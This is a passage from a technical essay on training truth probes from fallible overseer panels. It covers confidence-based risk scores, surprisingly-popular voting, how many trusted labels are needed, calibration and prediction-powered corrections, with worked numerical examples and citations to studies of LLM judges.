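Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, relative to other unlabelled items. If the percentiles are u, c and s, the risk score is

risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3)

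A single very high percentile is enough to make the risk score high. In one comparison of chatbot answers, every judge chose the wrong option. The first two percentiles were only 0.65 and 0.48, but the third was almost 1, so the risk score was 0.967.

The half of verdicts with the lowest risk scores had an average error rate of 14.7% across five benchmarks, compared with 17.4% for the half selected by the best simpler measure of uncertainty. The score also beat the simpler measures on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. In the strictest test, Ba and colleagues compared only items on which all judges voted the same way. Vote counts and Dawid–Skene probabilities can't separate such items, so both have an AUC of 0.5. The risk score reached 0.693, and the judges' average uncertainty reached 0.621.

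The method gets its extra information from the judges' confidence, so it assumes that judges tend to be less confident when they are wrong. If every judge is confidently wrong under all the conditions, the risk score will be low. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when judges share systematic errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tried something similar with probes. They took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe's score was to 0.5, closest first. For finding false claims, this ranking had an AUC of 0.705 with difference-in-means probes and 0.773 with logistic ones. In the top tenth of the ranking, 23.2% of the claims were false, compared with 10.2% overall.

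They also trained detectors on examples of false agreement. For the two kinds of probe, the detectors scored 0.824 and 0.728 on new claims from the same dataset, but 0.641 and 0.657 on unfamiliar datasets, below the simple ranking. Using both models' activations did not improve on using the better model's alone. An ordinary logistic truth probe trained on correct labels was better at finding the difference-in-means probes' errors, with an AUC of 0.90.

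I expect the ranking by certainty to work less well for a probe trained on a panel's labels. The probes in this study learned from correct labels, so they were often uncertain about the claims they got wrong. If a panel consistently labels a kind of false claim "true", a probe that learns this pattern can be as confident about those claims as about true claims.

### Asking overseers to predict one another

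A minority who know the right answer often also know that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to overrule mistaken majorities. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

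Their main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. In a simplified version, people know that about 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% if it weren't. Before consulting their own memory, they give Philadelphia a 58% chance.

Someone who remembers nothing about Harrisburg says yes. By Bayes' rule, this person is 67% confident and predicts that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or 86%, will say yes. Someone who does remember says no with 83% confidence and predicts that 71% will say yes. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and it is the right answer.

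Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In their example, 67% would say yes if it were the capital and 17% if it weren't, and people start by giving it a one in three chance:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
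| Average predicted share of yes answers | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite right answers, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Risk scores based on confidence have the same limit. People's predictions of the vote separate the two cases because each prediction lies between the vote share expected if the answer were yes and the share expected if it were no, while the actual share matches one of them.

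In experiments with people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote over 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It worked best on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors, and it made 14% fewer on general knowledge.

Results with language models have been worse. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers to each question from each of five open models and compared the rule with majority vote and three other methods. None was consistently better than a single answer. On yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. On the other datasets, it did about as well as chance. Some true labels would therefore be needed to know whether to follow the rule or reverse it.

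Shuo Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested several rules based on predictions with four language models judging 871 code-review items. All of them were about one percentage point less accurate than majority vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that a related method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, can reduce the weaknesses of majority voting under certain assumptions.

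One explanation for the poor results is that the models lack an informed minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models were better at predicting other models' answers than at identifying the truth, but rarely both knew the right answer and expected most other models to get it wrong.

Random slips can also make the rule give the wrong answer. Suppose every overseer knows that a claim is true and predicts that 98% will accept it, but 10% click "false" by mistake. "False" is then surprisingly popular, with 10% of the votes instead of the predicted 2%, so the rule overturns a correct majority.

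If no overseer has evidence of the truth, their predictions of one another's votes can't supply it. Suppose 90% of a panel would accept a claim whether or not it is true, and everyone knows this. The average prediction is 90% in both cases, and chance decides which answer gets slightly more votes than predicted. Physicists in 1880 could have predicted one another's votes on the aether almost perfectly, but none had the results of Michelson and Morley's later experiment.

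## What a small set of trusted labels adds

A few trusted labels can distinguish between explanations that fit the votes equally well. In the earlier example, A, B and C share a blind spot covering a tenth of the claims. The error rate estimated from their votes is about 1% on claims where all three agree, but the true rate is 11%. Trusted labels for 300 of these claims, chosen at random, should reveal about 4 errors if there is no blind spot and about 33 if there is.

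### How many labels, and on which claims

If a share p of the unanimous labels is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n:

| Unanimous claims checked | Upper limit if none is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong |
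| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% |

Refuting an overconfident model takes far fewer trusted labels than confirming a good one. In Gun's study of loan agreements, the Dawid–Skene model gave unanimous negatives a probability below 0.0001 of being wrong. Confirming that would take about 30,000 checks without an error. But if 5.2% were wrong, as Gun estimated, checking 100 of them at random would find at least one error more than 99% of the time.

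The limit applies to the average error rate over all the claims sampled. A panel with an error rate of 1% could still be wrong about every claim of a kind that makes up 1% of the total. Anyone who wants to use the probe on that kind of claim needs a separate sample of it.

The claims that divide the panel have the most doubtful labels, but spending trusted labels only on those claims misses the errors that all three overseers share. In the example, A, B and C disagree on 49% of the claims. Even if trusted labels replaced every one of those, 5.6% of all claims would still be wrongly labeled and unchecked. Checking only disputed claims also underestimates the overseers' accuracy. Without the blind spot, C is right on 70% of all claims but on only 40% of the disputed ones, because the sample leaves out the many claims that all three get right.

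Researchers can still check disputed claims at a higher rate than unanimous ones. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that corrections based on trusted labels are unbiased when the researcher knows each item's probability of selection, however bad the automatic labels are. One could check one in 10 disputed claims and one in 50 unanimous ones, then count each error found among the disputed claims as 10 errors and each one found among the unanimous claims as 50.

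### Measuring error rates and calibrating the panel

The most direct use of trusted labels is to count each overseer's mistakes, which takes far fewer claims than estimating error rates from the votes alone. Estimating error rates on a rare class still takes many labeled claims. If 98% of claims are true, 300 random claims contain only about 6 false ones, too few to estimate how often an overseer accepts a false claim.

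Trusted labels also show which overseers tend to err together. The votes of A, B, C and D fitted two explanations: either B and C share a source, or A and D do. When only B and C accept a claim, its probability of being true is 0.16 under the first explanation and 0.90 under the second. Ten trusted labels on such claims would almost always show which explanation is right. About one claim in 20 has this voting pattern, so a random sample of 200 claims would contain roughly ten.

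A panel of nine has 512 voting patterns, too many to check separately. Calibration is a cheaper alternative that first combines the votes into one score, then uses trusted labels to learn how often claims with each score are true. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asks whether it is better to calibrate the whole panel or to drop its weak members first. The study used four benchmarks on which judges choose the better of two answers, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Half of each benchmark supplied the trusted labels. If a judge was right on c of n of these items, each of that judge's votes got a weight of

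ln [(c + 1) / (n − c + 1)]

which is close to the log-odds weight from earlier but never infinite. A curve with three adjustable numbers then turned the panel's combined probability p into a calibrated one:

σ(a · ln p + b · ln(1 − p) + c)

Before calibration, dropping judges helped. On JudgeBench, all 38 judges together were right on 73.9% of the items, and the best five were right on 79.3%. One would expect this when a method treats correlated votes as separate evidence. After calibration, the full panel had a lower logistic loss than the best three or five judges on all four benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, for example, the loss was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the best five.

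These losses are too good to believe. In one test on JudgeBench, calibration raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%, which rescaling a single score can hardly do. Probably nearly all the correct answers had the same code, so the curve could be fitted to that code without using the judges' output. That would also explain why 30 labels seemed to be enough.

Li's theoretical argument is more convincing. If the true relation between votes and truth is known, an extra judge can't increase the expected loss, because the best rule can ignore that judge. Judges who are usually wrong can even help, since the rule can reverse their votes. With few trusted labels, however, weak judges add noise to the score. After 30 labels, a judge who guesses at random typically gets a weight of about 0.36, positive or negative, by chance. Thirty such judges would together add noise of about 2, nearly as much as the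 vote of a judge with 90% accuracy. With 300 labels, the noise falls to about 0.6. Keeping weak judges therefore makes sense if there are enough labels to estimate their weights, or if a penalty keeps uncertain weights close to zero.

Calibration based on votes alone makes a panel less overconfident, but it doesn't locate the blind spot. It would lower the probability assigned to any claim that A, B and C all accept from 0.99 to 0.89, whether or not the claim is in the blind spot. A probe trained on these labels would still learn to imitate the panel, but with less confidence.

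Li's method can also let the correction depend on features of the item, which helps when someone correctly suspects which feature matters. In the panel that is misled by confident wording, a claim that two overseers both accept is true 81% of the time. Calibrating confident and plain claims separately would show that the figure is 69% for confident claims and 99% for plain ones.

### Correcting the probe's loss

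Another approach leaves the panel's labels as they are and uses the trusted ones to correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for estimating quantities such as averages and regression coefficients. For the share of claims that are true, the estimate is

average panel label on the other claims + average of (trusted label − panel label) on the trusted claims

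Suppose a very large panel labels 90% of the claims correctly and labels the other 10%, which are all false, as true. It then labels 55% of the claims true when only 45% are. In 300 random trusted labels, about 30 will be "false" where the panel has "true", so the second term is about −10 points and the estimate comes out near 45%. If the panel has labeled many more claims than those 300, the estimate's standard error is 1.7 points. The 300 trusted labels alone would give a standard error of 2.9 points, and reaching 1.7 without the panel would take about 825 trusted labels.

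Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, apply the correction to a training loss, with a number λ that sets how much the panel counts:

corrected loss = L(trusted claims, trusted labels) + λ · [L(other claims, panel labels) − L(trusted claims, panel labels)]

L is the average logistic loss. If the trusted claims are a random sample, the bracketed term is zero on average for any fixed probe, so the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that true labels would give, whatever mistakes the panel makes. The probe trains on trusted labels alone when λ = 0 and uses the panel fully when λ = 1. Values in between suit a panel of middling quality. In the example with 45% true claims, the best λ for estimating that share is about 0.82.

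For a linear probe the correction has a simple form. If q is the panel's label and y the trusted one, then with λ = 1 the two terms for the trusted claims combine into

−average of (y − q)(w · h)

Trusted claims that the panel labelled correctly contribute nothing, and each one it got wrong pushes w towards the correct answer for that claim. In the panel that is misled by confident wording, a quarter of all claims are both false and confidently worded. A random sample of 300 would include about 75 of these, enough to remove most of the weight on confidence from a probe that reads only truth and wording.

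A probe with 4,096 weights is harder to correct. With 300 trusted labels and a panel that is wrong on 10% of the claims, the correction depends on the activations for about 30 claims, and training may be able to lower it indefinitely by making the weights larger. The guarantees in *PPI++* are for a fixed number of weights and a growing number of trusted labels. With only a few hundred labels, it would be safer to correct a few numbers, such as the weights on the panel-trained probe's score, the claim's length and its style. The correction also can't fix a blind spot that is missing from the trusted labels. If a blind spot covers 0.1% of the claims, there is a 74% chance that 300 random labels contain no example of it.

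Researchers already use such losses to train larger models. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains image generators on many synthetic preference labels and a few real ones, and *ABC-Align* (2026) adapts the approach to aligning AI models.

The same trusted labels shouldn't both fit the panel's weights and correct the result. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the correction. Otherwise the panel fits the trusted claims better than other claims, and the correction comes out too small. One could split the trusted labels in two, but *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) found it consistently more efficient to rotate the roles, as in the cross-fitting described earlier. Every label is then used for both fitting and correction, but never to correct a model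 it helped fit.

### A limit on what a panel can save

A researcher who has trained a probe will want to know how accurate it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a fallible judge can do little to reduce the number of true labels this requires. In their setting, each answer from a model is right or wrong, and a judge gives a cheap verdict on it. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the sample is random, no unbiased method can make n true labels worth more than

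n / (1 − ρ²)

however many verdicts the judge supplies. They then show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. The judge can therefore at best double the value of each true label.

If a probe and a panel are each right on 90% of claims, the panel's errors are as common as the probe errors the researcher is trying to count. In the best case ρ² is 0.44, so each trusted label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the panel. Measuring the probe's accuracy with a standard error of 1 point takes 900 trusted labels without the panel and at least 500 with it. A high rate of correct verdicts doesn't guarantee any reduction, because a judge who marked every answer of this probe as right would be correct 90% of the time and the researcher would still need all 900 labels.

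The theorem's condition holds whenever a probe is at least as accurate as its panel, as people hope it will be. It doesn't hold in the example about the share of true claims, where each label was worth about 2.75. In that example, the panel was right on 90% of the claims, and the share was only 45%.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often far smaller. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little. Larger gains are possible when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many errors as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four.

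Ranking probes by their agreement with a less accurate panel of overseers can reverse their order. Suppose several probes are right wherever the panel is right, and each also corrects some of the panel's errors. On true/false claims, every correction is a disagreement with the panel, so the best probe agrees with the panel least. Choosing the layer or the length of training by agreement with the panel would therefore select the worst of these probes. A few hundred trusted labels would probably be more useful for making this choice than for training.

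### Training on trusted labels alone

The panel may be unnecessary if a probe can learn from very few examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 examples of the rare class they wanted to detect and many ordinary examples. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 ordinary emails. The other was to detect when Llama-3.3-70B contradicted under pressure what it had said when asked neutrally, with 340 honest answers.

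Compared with training on equal numbers of both classes, adding the extra ordinary examples raised the AUC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The share of rare examples caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gain in AUC almost disappeared. On text messages instead of emails, the extra examples raised the AUC slightly but lowered the share of spam caught.

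Adding one synthetic example, written by a language model, for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Adding ten or twenty synthetic examples per real one made the probes worse on average, apparently because the probes learned the style of the synthetic text.

Both tasks are easier than judging hard claims. The researchers kept only emails that Gemma already classified correctly and questions that Llama had answered correctly without pressure, so the probes never had to find an answer the model lacked. All the ordinary examples also had correct labels. A panel that accepts nearly everything could supply 1,750 accepted claims, but if 5% of them were false, about 88 false claims would be labeled "true", compared with at most 10 trusted false ones. Training might still work, because the linear probes in the study gave both classes the same total weight, and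 the 88 would make up only 5% of the "true" class. The trusted false claims would have to include some that the whole panel accepted. At an error rate of 5%, finding ten of those would take checking about 200 accepted claims.

Training on trusted labels from easier tasks avoids that search but relies on the result carrying over to hard claims.

### When the trusted labels are wrong too

Trusted labels are often less trustworthy than the name suggests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used 54 code-quality cases as ground truth, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated to those experts labeled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with another model.

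Errors in the trusted labels can make the panel look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the panel makes the same errors. If 1% of the panel's unanimous labels are wrong and 2% of the trusted labels are wrong at random, the two will disagree on about 3% of the claims, so the panel's error rate will appear to be about three times its true value. Carefully rechecking those few disagreements would remove most of this distortion. If instead 5% of the unanimous labels are wrong and the trusted source makes half of the same mistakes and no others, the measured error rate is 2.5%. Rechecking the disagreements won't reveal the missing errors, because the panel and the trusted source agree on those claims.

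Random noise in a reference can also make judges appear to share a blind spot. Afrin and Shihab analyze this for judges who give numerical scores. If the reference is the real quality plus noise η, subtracting it from judge j's score gives an apparent error of eⱼ − η, where eⱼ is the judge's real error. Every judge's apparent error contains the same η, so if the noise is uncorrelated with the judges' real errors, it raises the covariance between any two judges' apparent errors by the variance of η.

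Suppose nine judges make independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has a noise variance of 0.5. The judges' apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, and the panel seems equivalent to only 2.5 independent judges. The nine real judges on AlphaNLI had almost the same figures, although their reference was the majority label from 100 people, which should contain less noise.

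The correction uses two references with separate noise, η₁ and η₂. Compare judge j with the first and judge k with the second, and average the product of their apparent errors:

average of (eⱼ − η₁)(eₖ − η₂) = average of eⱼ · eₖ

The other products average zero if the noise in each reference is unrelated to the judges' errors and to the noise in the other reference. This leaves the judges' real covariance, which is zero in this example. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

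In simulations, the corrected estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625. In a test on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but a guaranteed upper limit required adding a margin of about 0.61. Shrinking that margin to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs. The method can remove a known distortion, but a small set of trusted labels isn't enough to prove that the remaining shared error is small.

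### Where trusted labels could come from

For some hard claims, waiting is enough to get a trusted label. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and the course of an illness eventually shows whether a diagnosis was correct. These labels arrive late, and they can be ambiguous when people acted on the prediction, because their actions may have changed the outcome.

Formal proof gives very reliable labels in mathematics and for some properties of software. A proof checker verifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the original claim. A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a claim is false, so labeling a claim false requires a counterexample or a proof of its negation.

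Physical measurement settled whether the aether exists, and biopsies provided the correct labels for the mammograms in the study by Raykar and colleagues. But doctors rarely biopsy a region that every radiologist considers harmless, so labels from ordinary care tend to leave out the tumours that all the radiologists missed.

Slower expert work covers the widest range of claims. An expert with a week, the original data and permission to run experiments may catch what a panel with ten minutes missed. The extra time helps less if the expert has the same training and reads the same sources as the panel.

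All of these sources overrepresent claims that are easier to check, while the guarantees assume that every claim had a known chance of selection. Suppose only 80% of the unanimous claims are checkable, and 300 random checks among those find no errors. The error rate is then below 1% for the checkable claims but unknown for the rest, so the upper limit for all unanimous claims is about 21%. A correction learned on easy items also may not work on hard ones. In Li's experiments, calibrating on hard items cut the loss on easy items from 4.92 to 0.075, but calibrating on easy items only cut the loss on hard ones from 3.49 to 0.49. The suspected coding problem may affect these figures too, though it is plausible that calibration transfers better from hard items to easy ones than the reverse.

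It is therefore better to draw the random sample first and then do whatever work is needed to check each claim in it than to collect claims that already have answers. Some claims will remain unresolved, and it is safer to count them as errors. If 285 of 300 sampled claims have correct labels and the other 15 cannot be checked, counting the 15 as errors puts the error rate below about 8% with 95% confidence. Leaving them out would lower that limit to about 1%.
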